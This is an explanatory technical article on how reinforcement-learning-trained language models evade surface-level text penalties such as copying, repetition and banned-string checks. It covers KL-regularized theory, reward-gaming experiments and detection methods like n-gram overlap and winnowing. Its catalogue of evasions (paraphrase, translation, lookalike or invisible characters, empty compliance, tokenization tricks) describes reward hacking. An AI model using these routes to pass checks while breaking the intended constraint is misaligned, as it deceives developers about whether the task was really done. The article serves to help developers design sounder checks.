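# How trained language models get around surface-level text penalties in reward functions

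## What a textual penalty is and what it is meant to prevent

A language model writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It first learns to predict a large body of existing text, and its developers then train it towards the answers they want. For this later stage they often use reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores each text the model writes and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Many reward functions include a textual penalty, which lowers the score when a program finds something unwanted in the text, such as a banned phrase or a sentence copied from a source.

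The check is the program that reads the text and returns a score. The intended constraint is what the developer wants the text to avoid or respect. The two can differ. For example, a check for copying typically compares runs of words, but the developer may care about whether the model added anything of its own, which comparing runs of words doesn't measure. An evasion is text that passes the check but violates the intended constraint. The term doesn't imply that the model intended to evade the check, because training favours whatever scores well, including evasions.

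### How a reward changes a model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the texts it may produce for a given prompt. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of its first reasoning model, describes Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used way to adjust that distribution. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward function scores each one, and training subtracts the group's average from every score. Training then makes the words of above-average answers more likely in that context and those of below-average answers less likely.

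Suppose four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. The slightly changed policy then writes a new group of answers, and the cycle repeats. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of cheating in programming tasks, used 120 such rounds in its main comparison, each with eight attempts at one problem. The policy receives only the score for each attempt, not the reason for it.

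With a penalty added, the reward is

R(x, y) = T(x, y) − λ · C(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, including any source text in it, and y is the text the policy wrote. T is the task reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. C is the check's score, commonly between 0 for a clean text and 1 for a clear violation. The weight λ (lambda) is a positive number the developer picks. R is the total reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise its average. Jiang and colleagues use this form with a monitor's score in place of C.

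Suppose the best of the four answers, with a task reward of 0.9, is a copy with C = 1. With λ = 0.5, its reward drops to 0.4 and the group average drops to 0.475, so training now makes the copy less likely. With λ = 0.1, the copy still gets 0.8 and remains the best answer in its group. The effect of a weight therefore depends on its size relative to the task reward. Jiang and colleagues note a case of this in their own setting, where the task reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. With λ at 1 or below, a cheat that the monitor has detected can still score above an honest failure.

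### Penalties in use

The simplest check is whether two strings are identical. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries so that a search engine would return better documents. The task reward was NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the first ten results put relevant documents near the top. Modern search engines already do well on the original queries, so the model could safely get a decent score by copying the query unchanged, and it learned to do so. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever the output equalled the input. They give the deduction as 0.05 in their description and 0.02 in the experiment that isolates it.

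The penalty added little in that experiment because a change of prompt had already led the model to change most queries. Under a prompt that told it to keep a query it could not improve, the model changed 50.9% of queries. A prompt that encouraged rewriting raised this to 95.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 99.8%, while NDCG@10 fell from 0.694 to 0.692. Wang and colleagues suspect that some queries were best left alone. The modification rate also appears to measure the same thing as the penalty, so adding a comma to a query would reduce the penalty and raise the rate.

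*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) describes a more forgiving version. It subtracts 0.5 from the reward when the output equals the source sentence, unless the human-written reference also equals the source. This exception lets the model leave an already simple sentence unchanged without a penalty.

Other checks need no source. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a medical model with a reward that scored longer wrong answers higher than shorter ones, to encourage fuller reasoning. The model began to pad its answers with repeated phrases, so Adly and colleagues added a penalty on repeated three-word runs (a run of n consecutive words or characters is called an n-gram). Their check splits the text into words, compares the number of distinct runs with the total, and imposes a negative reward once repetition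 passes a threshold.

*OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which describes a system for detecting forged images and text, gives a formula for a similar penalty with no threshold. The penalty is one minus the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the total number of three-word sequences. For example, "the patient has fever the patient has fever" contains six sequences, of which four are distinct, so the penalty is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. A text that never repeats a sequence gets a penalty of 0, even if it makes no sense.

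Reward functions still need such a term. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small model's repetition score on story writing rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after it trained on a signal from verifying its own stories.

A penalty can also take the form of a bonus. During early work on *Magistral*, training on mathematics and code often produced answers that mixed languages. The developers removed formulas and code blocks, ran a language classifier on the remaining text, and added 0.1 to the reward if the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all classified as the same language. A correct answer earned 0.9. Withholding the 0.1 bonus has the same effect here as subtracting 0.1, because training compares each answer only with the average of its group, so a constant added to every answer's reward cancels out.

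Some designs use a hard gate instead of subtracting a penalty. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) does both, subtracting weighted penalties for length and repetition and putting a hard gate on the language of the output.

### Wording, content and credit

"Do not copy" can mean at least three things, and a developer who writes a copying penalty has to decide which. A wording constraint forbids reusing the source's phrases. A content constraint forbids reusing what the source conveys, even in different words. A credit constraint forbids taking an idea without acknowledging its source.

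If the source sentence is "Cities should charge drivers more at rush hour because roads are scarcest then," a model might write, "Road space runs short when everyone commutes, so peak-time motorists ought to pay a higher toll." This paraphrase fully meets the wording constraint because the two sentences share no words, and therefore no three-word run. But it fully breaks the content constraint because it makes the same recommendation for the same reason. If the model opens with the name of the person who proposed the charge, it meets the credit constraint but still reuses the content. The model might instead write that a museum should raise ticket prices on Saturdays, when its galleries are fullest. The words and content are then new, and only the idea of pricing by scarcity carries over. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the model credits the source.

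Definitions of plagiarism tend to focus on credit. *Academic Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp, 2019), a review of 239 research papers, defines it as using ideas, content or structures without appropriate acknowledgement where readers expect originality. The US rule on misconduct in public-health research, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Plagiarism*, also covers another person's ideas, processes, results or words. It includes near-verbatim copying that misleads readers about who contributed what, but exempts limited reuse of stock phrases for a common method. A word-overlap check would penalize those stock phrases but not the museum sentence.

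*Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) applies a similar scheme to machine-written text, with categories for verbatim, paraphrase and idea plagiarism. Its idea category covers core content retold in longer or shorter form, which is closer to reusing content than to borrowing an idea. The boundaries between these categories are not standard, so a reported "copying rate" depends on what the check counts.

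Sometimes the developer wants to constrain only the wording. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) penalizes a model whose reasoning repeats phrases from its own final answer. It deliberately leaves paraphrase unpenalized, because useful reasoning should resemble the answer in meaning. Rewording the answer in the reasoning is therefore not evasion in that system, though it would be if the penalty were meant to stop the reuse of content.

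Copying can also be useful. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, found that models answering questions about long documents transcribe large passages into their reasoning. Their penalty is 0.3 times the share of three-token runs in the reasoning that also occur in irrelevant parts of the document (a token is a word or piece of a word). By itself, the penalty lowered a model's average score over four benchmarks to 72.0, compared with 78.5 for training on correctness alone. Adding a small reward for overlap with the relevant passages raised the average to 81.3. Fang and colleagues wanted the models to copy relevant passages and not irrelevant ones, but penalizing irrelevant copying discouraged relevant copying as well.

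### Ways round a check

Evasions of textual checks fall mostly under four headings:

- Paraphrase: the text keeps the meaning and changes the words or their order.
- Translation: the text carries the same content in another language, or comes back from one in different words.
- Disguised characters: the text looks the same to a reader, but contains lookalike letters, odd spacing or altered spellings that break a string match.
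- Empty compliance: the text satisfies the rule by containing little or nothing, or by leaving the task undone.

The last of these can be easy to miss in a single line of a formula. *SimPOTrans* (2026), on live speech translation, penalizes word overlap between neighbouring pieces of output and sets the overlap to zero when either piece contains no word runs. An empty piece therefore incurs no overlap penalty, so the quality term has to penalize it. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* instead assigns the full penalty when there are no reasoning sentences to examine.

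### What plagiarism detection can measure

People disguised copied text long before anyone trained a model against a check, and computer scientists have spent decades trying to detect it. Novak, Joy and Kermek (2019) trace papers on plagiarized program code back to the 1970s. For prose, Foltýnek and colleagues rank the forms of plagiarism by how heavily they disguise the source, from literal copying, through technical tricks and synonyms, then translation and paraphrase, to reuse of structure or ideas alone. Three of the four evasion routes appear in that ranking, and the fourth, empty compliance, is missing because a student gains nothing by submitting empty work.

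Only one of the papers that Foltýnek and colleagues collected dealt with detecting technical disguise. An earlier review, *State of the Art in Detecting Academic Plagiarism*, found that character-based comparison reliably caught verbatim and moderately disguised copies, but that detecting paraphrase, translation and borrowed ideas was still a research problem.

Reading these results requires an understanding of recall and precision. Suppose a check scores ten texts, four of which are copies. The copies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the six original texts score 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The developer flags everything above 0.5, which catches two copies and one original text. Recall is the share of true violations that the check flags, here two of four, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are true violations, here two of three, or 67%. Precision depends on how common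 copying is. If there were sixty original texts with the same distribution of scores, the check would flag ten of them, and precision would fall to 17% while recall stayed the same.

AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent text, with a tie counting as half. Four copies and six innocent texts make 24 pairs, and the copy scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

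All three numbers describe a check on a particular set of texts. If training turns every copy into the kind that scored 0.2, recall falls from 50% to zero and AUC from 0.83 to 0.5, even though the check is unchanged. Human plagiarists do adapt, and Foltýnek and colleagues note that better detection led to a rise in paid ghostwriting. But nearly all the experiments in the plagiarism literature are fixed-text tests, which measure a check on texts that did not come from training against it. This is the literature's main limit as evidence about penalties. A test under training measures the check on the output of a policy trained against it.

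Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) show clearly in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* how far a reward can diverge from the quality it is meant to measure. They treated completing a Sudoku grid as a writing task, trained a small classifier to recognize valid grids, and used its output as the reward. Among a million training examples, they planted 500 invalid grids labelled as valid, all ending in the digit 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on new examples of the same kind, but a policy trained against it soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7. The reward rose above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid at any point in training. By comparison, 74.7% of grids were valid when a generator was trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the planted errors.

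The models were tiny, the flaw was deliberate, and the classifier supplied the whole reward instead of a penalty. The mechanism does not depend on those conditions, because errors on rare texts barely affect the result of a test on fixed texts, and training can make the rare texts common. Jiang and colleagues found that a word-based detector of cheating code was accurate on stored examples but failed once its score became the penalty. A check's good result in plagiarism research is therefore weak evidence that it will keep working as a penalty. A poor result is stronger evidence that it will fail, since a check that misses ordinary paraphrases leaves a gap that a model can learn to exploit from the first round of training.

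## Why training moves text to the nearest unpenalized version

When training makes a penalized text less likely, other texts must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1. In a common form of training, the developer also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting version. A short calculation shows that probability then moves to texts that the starting model was already fairly likely to write and that still receive reward for the task. When the reward function penalizes copying, a paraphrase often meets both conditions.

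"Nearest" therefore depends more on what the starting model is likely to write than on how similar the wording is. Replacing one letter with a lookalike barely changes how a text looks, but the new version is far away in this sense because the starting model almost never makes such substitutions.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from what happens without the charge for drifting. A policy that maximizes average reward alone puts all its probability on the text that scores highest, or on several texts if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward, and in practice it shows up as repetitive and less fluent writing. Developers therefore often maximize

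J(π) = (average of R under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, R is the total reward including any textual penalty, and β (beta) is a positive number that sets the price of drifting. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all texts y and is zero when the policy matches the starting model. If the policy always writes one text, and the starting model gave that text a probability of 0.05, the sum is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0.

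To find the best policy, consider moving a little probability from one text to another. As the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, extra probability on a text y changes the objective at the rate

R(y) − β · (log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1)

At the best policy this rate is the same for every text. Otherwise, moving probability from a text with a low rate to one with a high rate would raise J. Setting the rate equal to a constant and rearranging gives

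π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy thus multiplies each text's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a smaller β makes the growth steeper.

Solving the formula for R and substituting the result into the objective gives J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the only policy that maximizes J.

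Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also consider a total ban, such as a rule that a dialogue system must never curse. A ban sets the probability of every forbidden text to zero and scales up the probabilities of all other texts by the same factor. This works well for cursing, because the rest of what the model would have written is acceptable. A ban on verbatim copying works the same way, but the texts it still allows include paraphrases of the source.

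### Why the penalty does not favour new content over paraphrase

Dividing the formula for one text, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · exp([R(a) − R(b)] / β)

If the check finds nothing in either text, the penalty λ · C is zero for both, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same with the penalty as without it, however large the penalty on other texts. If the two texts also have the same task reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays as it was in the starting model.

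GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, highlight this second case because it harms diversity. A model that can solve a problem in a common way and a rare way will keep using the common way more often, and lowering β does not change this. They address the problem by adding reward to good answers that the starting model rarely gives.

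This result implies that when a penalty on copying makes verbatim copies less likely, the probabilities of paraphrases and new content rise by the same factor. To change how likely one is relative to the other, the developer needs a reward term that scores them differently.

### A worked example

Suppose a model initially copies its source verbatim with probability 0.70, paraphrases it with probability 0.05, and writes different content with probability 0.25. The developer wants different content, but the task reward is 1 for the source's content in any wording and 0 for anything else. This could happen if a grader compares each answer with a reference drawn from the same source.

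With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a starting probability by exp(2), or about 7.4. If verbatim text is banned completely, paraphrase gets the reward and has a weight of 0.05 × 7.4 = 0.37, while different content gets no reward and keeps its original 0.25. The probability of paraphrase is then 0.37/(0.37 + 0.25), or about 0.60. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55, and the probability of paraphrase rises to about 0.92.

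| Setting | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Different content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| No penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Verbatim ban, β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Verbatim ban, β = 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Verbatim ban, task reward equal for all | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Ban plus 90% paraphrase check, β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Ban plus 90% paraphrase check, β = 0.25 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

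The 0.60 is a compromise between reward and drift. With β = 0.5 and the ban in place, the best policy has an objective of −0.24. A policy that only paraphrased would score lower, at −0.50, because its extra drift would outweigh its extra reward. A policy that dropped verbatim copies and rescaled the rest would also score lower, at −0.44, because it would get little reward, even though it would drift less.

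Most of the increase in paraphrase comes from the task reward. If that reward did not depend on the content, the ban would raise the probability of paraphrase only to 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, through rescaling. A developer can learn a good deal about the likely evasions by asking whether the task still rewards what the penalty is meant to discourage.

A finite penalty causes a weaker shift in the same direction. With β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the task reward for a verbatim copy, yet verbatim copying remains at 0.53 because it was so likely under the starting model. With λ = 2, verbatim copying falls to 0.13 and paraphrase rises to 0.52.

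Now suppose the developer adds a second check that finds 90% of paraphrases and bans those too. The undetected paraphrases have a starting probability of only 0.005. After training they have about 0.13 with β = 0.5 and about 0.52 with β = 0.25. In general, for this example,

odds of paraphrase against different content = (1 − recall) × (0.05/0.25) × exp(1/β)

Raising the check's recall from zero to 90% divides these odds by 10. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies them by 7.4, which undoes most of the improvement. With β = 0.1, paraphrases would reach a probability of about 0.98 even if the check found 99% of them.

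A check's recall on a fixed collection of texts is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will write after training. In this example, the second check's recall drops from 90% to zero because the trained policy writes only the paraphrases that the check misses.

The example's β values are not extreme. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. For a reward difference of 1, the multiplier is about 28 at β = 0.3 and about 70 billion at β = 0.04.

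Raising β is not a reliable fix either. In that comparison, the model trained with β = 0.3 solved only 20.7% of the problems in one task family within eight attempts, compared with 81.6% for a method that replays earlier solutions. In another family, the KL penalty did slightly better (82.5% against 79.7%). A higher β also weakens the textual penalty, because it pulls the policy back towards a starting model that copies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reward maximization itself pushes the model to concentrate on a few outputs, and that a KL term only counteracts this pressure and must be carefully tuned to do so.

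### Where the formula is too simple

Many training runs have no KL term, but they can still favour solutions close to the starting model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a version of this for rewards that are either pass or fail. Sampling texts from a policy and discarding the failures produces the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from that policy, among all distributions containing only passing texts. The paper treats training as a series of such reweightings and shows that, under some regularity conditions, training converges to the passing policy nearest the starting model. In the worked example, if only a reworded version of the source's content passes, that policy paraphrases every time.

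Their experiments support this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use without a KL term, and compared reinforcement learning with training on supplied answers. At similar accuracy, the reinforcement-learning models had drifted less from the starting model. On the science questions, two methods that learned from the model's own answers kept the model closer to its starting point than two that learned from outside answers. Also learning from wrong answers made little difference.

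The formula also assumes that training has run to completion and found every high-reward text. In practice, the policy has to write an evasion before the reward can reinforce it, so a short training run can miss a weakness that a longer one would reveal. With eight answers per prompt, a paraphrase with a probability of 0.05 appears in about a third of the groups. A copy disguised with lookalike letters might have a probability of one in a million. The chance of it appearing at all in the 120 rounds of eight attempts that Jiang and colleagues used would be about one in a thousand. Yet if the checks caught every verbatim copy and paraphrase, the formula with β = 0.05 would give this disguised copy more than 99.9% of the final probability.

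Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a penalty directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the policy writes that text during training. They trained a small model to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so that they could calculate the total probability of completions containing words from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little further progress, because the policy rarely wrote the remaining bad completions.

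A single update can also change the ratio between the probabilities of unpenalized texts. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analysed training on penalized answers alone. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.6 to "scarce", 0.3 to "limited" and 0.1 to "few" as the next word in a sentence. If it writes "scarce" and is penalized, the update changes the scores behind these probabilities in proportion to −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. The score for "limited" rises three times as much as the score for "few", so the ratio of their probabilities rises above three to one.

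Zhu and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model that learned only from its wrong answers solved 94.0% of the problems in a mathematics test on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after ordinary training on right and wrong answers. Lowering the probability of wrong answers raised the probability of alternatives the model was already fairly likely to produce, many of which were correct. When the penalty is for copying, the likely alternative to a source's word may well be a synonym.

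Finally, the formula treats each text as if it could be adjusted separately, but a real update changes parameters that the model uses for all its texts. Penalizing a verbatim copy might therefore make close paraphrases less likely too, which would help the developer. But rewarding one successful paraphrase might also make the model paraphrase other sources.

### Training on a check that accepts errors

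Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study this problem for a check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The wrong answers it accepts correspond to evasions. The check gives them the same reward as correct answers, so the reward itself favours neither.

In their simplest case, the model has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score. Under plain gradient training the log of the ratio of errors to correct answers changes at the rate

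(1 − p) · (p_H − p_G)

where p_H is the probability of the accepted error, p_G is the probability of the correct answer, and p is their sum. The more common of the two pulls further ahead. In a model with shared parameters, the direction also depends on whether the changes that separate correct answers from rejected ones happen to favour the errors.

Their language-model experiment shows how large the shift can be. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, then six digits to convert. A correct answer had all twelve output digits right, but the check covered only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and an incorrect beginning, so a model could pass by copying it.

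Moya and colleagues first trained a half-billion-parameter model on examples of correct, hint-copying and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of Group Relative Policy Optimization without a KL penalty, and repeated this with five random seeds. On test prompts, the average share of accepted answers rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The constant-ratio result would have predicted about 44% correct answers, because it assumes that training preserves the starting ratio between correct answers and accepted errors. The model had already learned to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment measures how training amplifies an existing evasion but not how a model discovers one.

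Moya and colleagues also prove that, in general, no monitor can detect such errors from the training record alone. They compare two runs with the same starting model, prompts, check and random choices, where every accepted answer is correct in one run but some are wrong in the other. Since training uses only the check's score, both runs produce the same answer, reward and update at every step. A monitor that relies only on this record must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither.

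A similar argument shows that no update is guaranteed to remove the accepted errors and keep the correct answers. If the two groups swapped places, the record of accepted answers would stay the same, so an update that removed the errors in one case would remove the correct answers in the other. This only rules out a method that works for every possible labelling of the accepted answers. A reader who can recognize a paraphrase is using outside knowledge and may be able to remove the errors.

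A KL penalty does not provide that knowledge, because it limits how much the probability of errors can change but not whether it rises or falls. The limit can also be loose. In the worked example, if a banned text earns zero reward, the bound with β = 0.5 allows the probability of paraphrase to change by as much as 0.97.

### What audits can correct

Audits can supply the missing information about whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use them to add a correction that lowers the probability of the errors found. They first remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate is growing. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so any probability the remaining correction takes from errors goes to correct answers. They prove that errors become rarer and correct answers more common whenever the correction is stronger than the pressure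 towards errors from the check's reward.

The theorem also limits q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, after training time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−ακt) · q(0) + [D / (4ακ)] · (1 − e^(−ακt))

Here α is the weight of the correction, κ is a lower limit on how effectively it acts on the errors, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. The effect of the initial errors fades with time, but continuing pressure can leave some error, which shrinks as the correction gets stronger. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, audits that cover every error the policy produces, and a correction that stays effective throughout training.

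In the digit experiment, auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct test answers to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. A simpler correction that did not adjust for the acceptance rate was slower early on but ended about as well, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter. The correctness labels therefore seem to matter more than the exact form of the correction.

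The conditions favoured auditing because the labels were exact, the main evasion was easy to identify, and any accepted answer could be selected for audit. Auditors of a copying penalty would have to recognize borrowed content in new words, and the correction cannot make a paraphrase less likely if both the check and the auditors miss it. The guarantee also assumes that the check accepts every correct answer. A word-overlap check that flags stock phrases breaks this assumption, and acceptable texts can then become rarer overall even while the audits reduce evasions.

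## Banned strings and word-overlap checks

A wording check compares characters or words without regard to their meaning. It takes little enough compute to run on every text a policy generates during training, and it always gives the same text the same score. These checks differ mainly in how much editing a text needs to score zero.

### Exact matches and shared runs

The simplest check searches the output for a banned string. A ban on "cat" would also penalize "education", so developers usually count a match only when no letter comes directly before or after it.

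A program can detect copying from a source without a list of banned strings by measuring the longest run of words that the source and the output share. It makes a grid with a row for each source word and a column for each output word. In each cell, it writes 0 if the two words differ, or one more than the number diagonally above and to the left if they match. The largest number in the grid is the length of the longest shared run.

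A single changed word breaks a run in two. The longest common subsequence is less sensitive to such changes because it counts words that occur in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. The program fills in the grid the same way, except that where two words differ it copies the larger of the numbers above and to the left. ROUGE-L, a score first developed for grading automatic summaries, converts the length of this subsequence into a number from 0 to 1.

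### Overlap between sets of n-grams

An n-gram check ignores where in the text the matches fall. It lists the distinct runs of n words in each text and compares the two lists, often with the Jaccard score:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A is the set of n-grams in the source and B is the set in the output. The top of the fraction counts the n-grams in both, and the bottom counts those in either.

The earlier sentence "Cities should charge drivers more at rush hour because roads are scarcest then" has 13 words, which form 11 three-word runs, or trigrams, such as "cities should charge" and "should charge drivers". A lightly edited copy might read, "Cities should charge motorists more at rush hour because roads are busiest then." The first substitution changes three trigrams and the second, near the end, changes two, so the sentences share six. Together they have 11 + 11 − 6 = 16 distinct trigrams,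 so J = 6/16, or about 0.38.

Changing every third word of the source gives "Cities should bill drivers more during rush hour since roads are fullest then." Every trigram includes one of the four new words, so the score is 0, although the other nine words are unchanged. The earlier paraphrase about road space and peak-time motorists, which shares no words with the source, also scores 0. The last row of the table gives the scores for a sentence with different content, "A museum should raise ticket prices on Saturdays, when its galleries are fullest."

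| Output | Shared trigrams | Jaccard | Longest shared run | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 11 | 1.00 | 13 words | 1.00 |
| Two words changed | 6 | 0.38 | 7 words | 0.85 |
| Every third word changed | 0 | 0 | 2 words | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 words | 0 |
| Museum sentence | 0 | 0 | 1 word | 0.15 |

ROUGE-L still detects the version with every third word changed. But it gives the museum sentence a higher score than the paraphrase, because the museum sentence happens to share "should" and "are" with the source. A penalty based on ROUGE-L would therefore be slightly smaller for the paraphrase than for new content.

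Shorter n-grams are harder to evade, since the policy has to change words more often, but they also match more often by accident. The right length depends on how much text the check compares against. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) compared machine-written stories with the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. For Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, 97.4% of the 5-grams in its stories appeared in the Pile, but only 7.5% of the 11-grams did. A penalty on 5-grams would be nearly the same for every story, so training that subtracts a group average would cancel most of it.

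Training could also lower this penalty by teaching the policy to pad what it copies. Suppose the policy copies the 13-word sentence exactly and adds 100 new words. The output then has 111 trigrams, of which 11 come from the source, so J = 11/111, or about 0.10. Dividing by the number of trigrams in the source instead gives 11/11 = 1, so padding no longer helps, but a page copied from a long book then scores close to 0. Measuring the longest run of words shared with the source avoids both problems.

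Practical checks therefore combine several measures. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of machine-written fiction, counts a story as nearly verbatim if shared 8-grams cover at least 5% of it, at least four of those 8-grams are distinct, and the longest shared span is at least 30 tokens. A separate test looks for any shared 13-gram. Both tests discount overlap that also appears between mismatched human stories. Of 50,672 comparisons, 352 (0.70%) found a shared 13-gram, and the rate of nearly verbatim stories ranged from 0.07% to 0.32% across five recent models.

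Models can copy much more when the task invites it. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) measured how much existing text models reused when imitating people's reviews. Gemini 3 Pro reproduced 690 to 743 sentences exactly, depending on the prompt, and its average best-match Jaccard score was above 0.9. GPT 5.2 reproduced two or three, with an average score of about 0.15. Claude Opus and DeepSeek 3.2 fell in between, but their overlap was lower than that between two sets of reviews by the same author. A penalty that pushed overlap to zero would therefore make models repeat less than people do in their own writing.

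### Fingerprints for large collections

Comparing an output with millions of documents requires an index, and an index of every n-gram would be larger than the documents. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes how to keep only a small selection, called fingerprints, and still find every long match.

The program first removes spaces and punctuation, then converts each run of k characters into a number called a hash. A rolling hash makes this fast by treating characters as digits and calculating each hash from the previous one, without rereading the whole run. For example, if k = 3, the digits 3141 contain the runs 314 and 141. The program gets from 314 to 141 by dropping the first digit, shifting the rest and adding the next one: (314 − 300) × 10 + 1 = 141.

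Next, the program selects which hashes to keep. Keeping every tenth one fails, because a single character added at the beginning shifts all the positions. Keeping only the hashes divisible by a fixed number avoids this but can leave long gaps. In 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters without a hash divisible by 50.

Their solution, winnowing, slides a window of w consecutive hashes along the text and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost if there is a tie. Suppose the first seven hashes are 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50 and 17, and w = 4. The first 17 is the smallest hash in each of the first three windows. The fourth window contains both 17s, so winnowing keeps the later one. Neighbouring windows usually have the same smallest hash, so winnowing keeps few hashes. In the paper's example, 17 hashes yield five fingerprints.

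If two texts share a run of at least w + k − 1 characters, that run contains w consecutive hashes, which fill one window. The window is identical in both texts, so the program keeps the same hash from each and finds the match. With k = 5 and w = 4, the program finds every shared run of eight characters or more. Runs shorter than k characters never match, and runs between the two lengths may or may not.

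When hashes are random, winnowing keeps 2/(w + 1) of them. Schleimer and colleagues prove that any method that chooses a hash from each window based only on the window's contents must keep at least 1.5/(w + 1). In their web experiment, with k = 50 and w = 100, winnowing kept 1.99% of the hashes, close to the predicted 1.98%. These settings guarantee detection of shared runs of 149 characters.

Winnowing makes a check faster and its index smaller, but it doesn't make the check more sensitive. A text that differs from its source at least once in every k characters shares no fingerprints with it, unless two hashes happen to collide. A developer penalizing copying from a single prompt can feasibly compare every n-gram and doesn't need fingerprints.

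### Disguised characters and normalization

All these checks compare character codes, which can differ between texts that look the same. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, contains letters from different alphabets that look alike, alternative encodings of the same accented letter, and characters that take up no visible space. Changes of case, spacing or punctuation can also break a match. The remedy is to normalize the source and the output in the same way before comparing them:

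1. Convert both texts to one standard Unicode form, which merges alternative encodings of the same character.
2. Map lookalike letters to a single version and delete invisible characters, since the standard forms leave most of these alone.
3. Convert all letters to lower case.
4. Remove punctuation, and reduce each stretch of spaces, tabs and line breaks to a single space or to nothing.

Schleimer and colleagues write that every scheme they knew of used a first pass of this kind. For program code, this pass can also replace every variable name with the same letter.

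A check for banned strings should compare characters, not the model's tokens. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, gave a translation model lists of Czech words to avoid. In one case the model put a quotation mark directly before a banned word, which changed how the word was split into tokens. The ban covered only the original split, so it didn't block the word.

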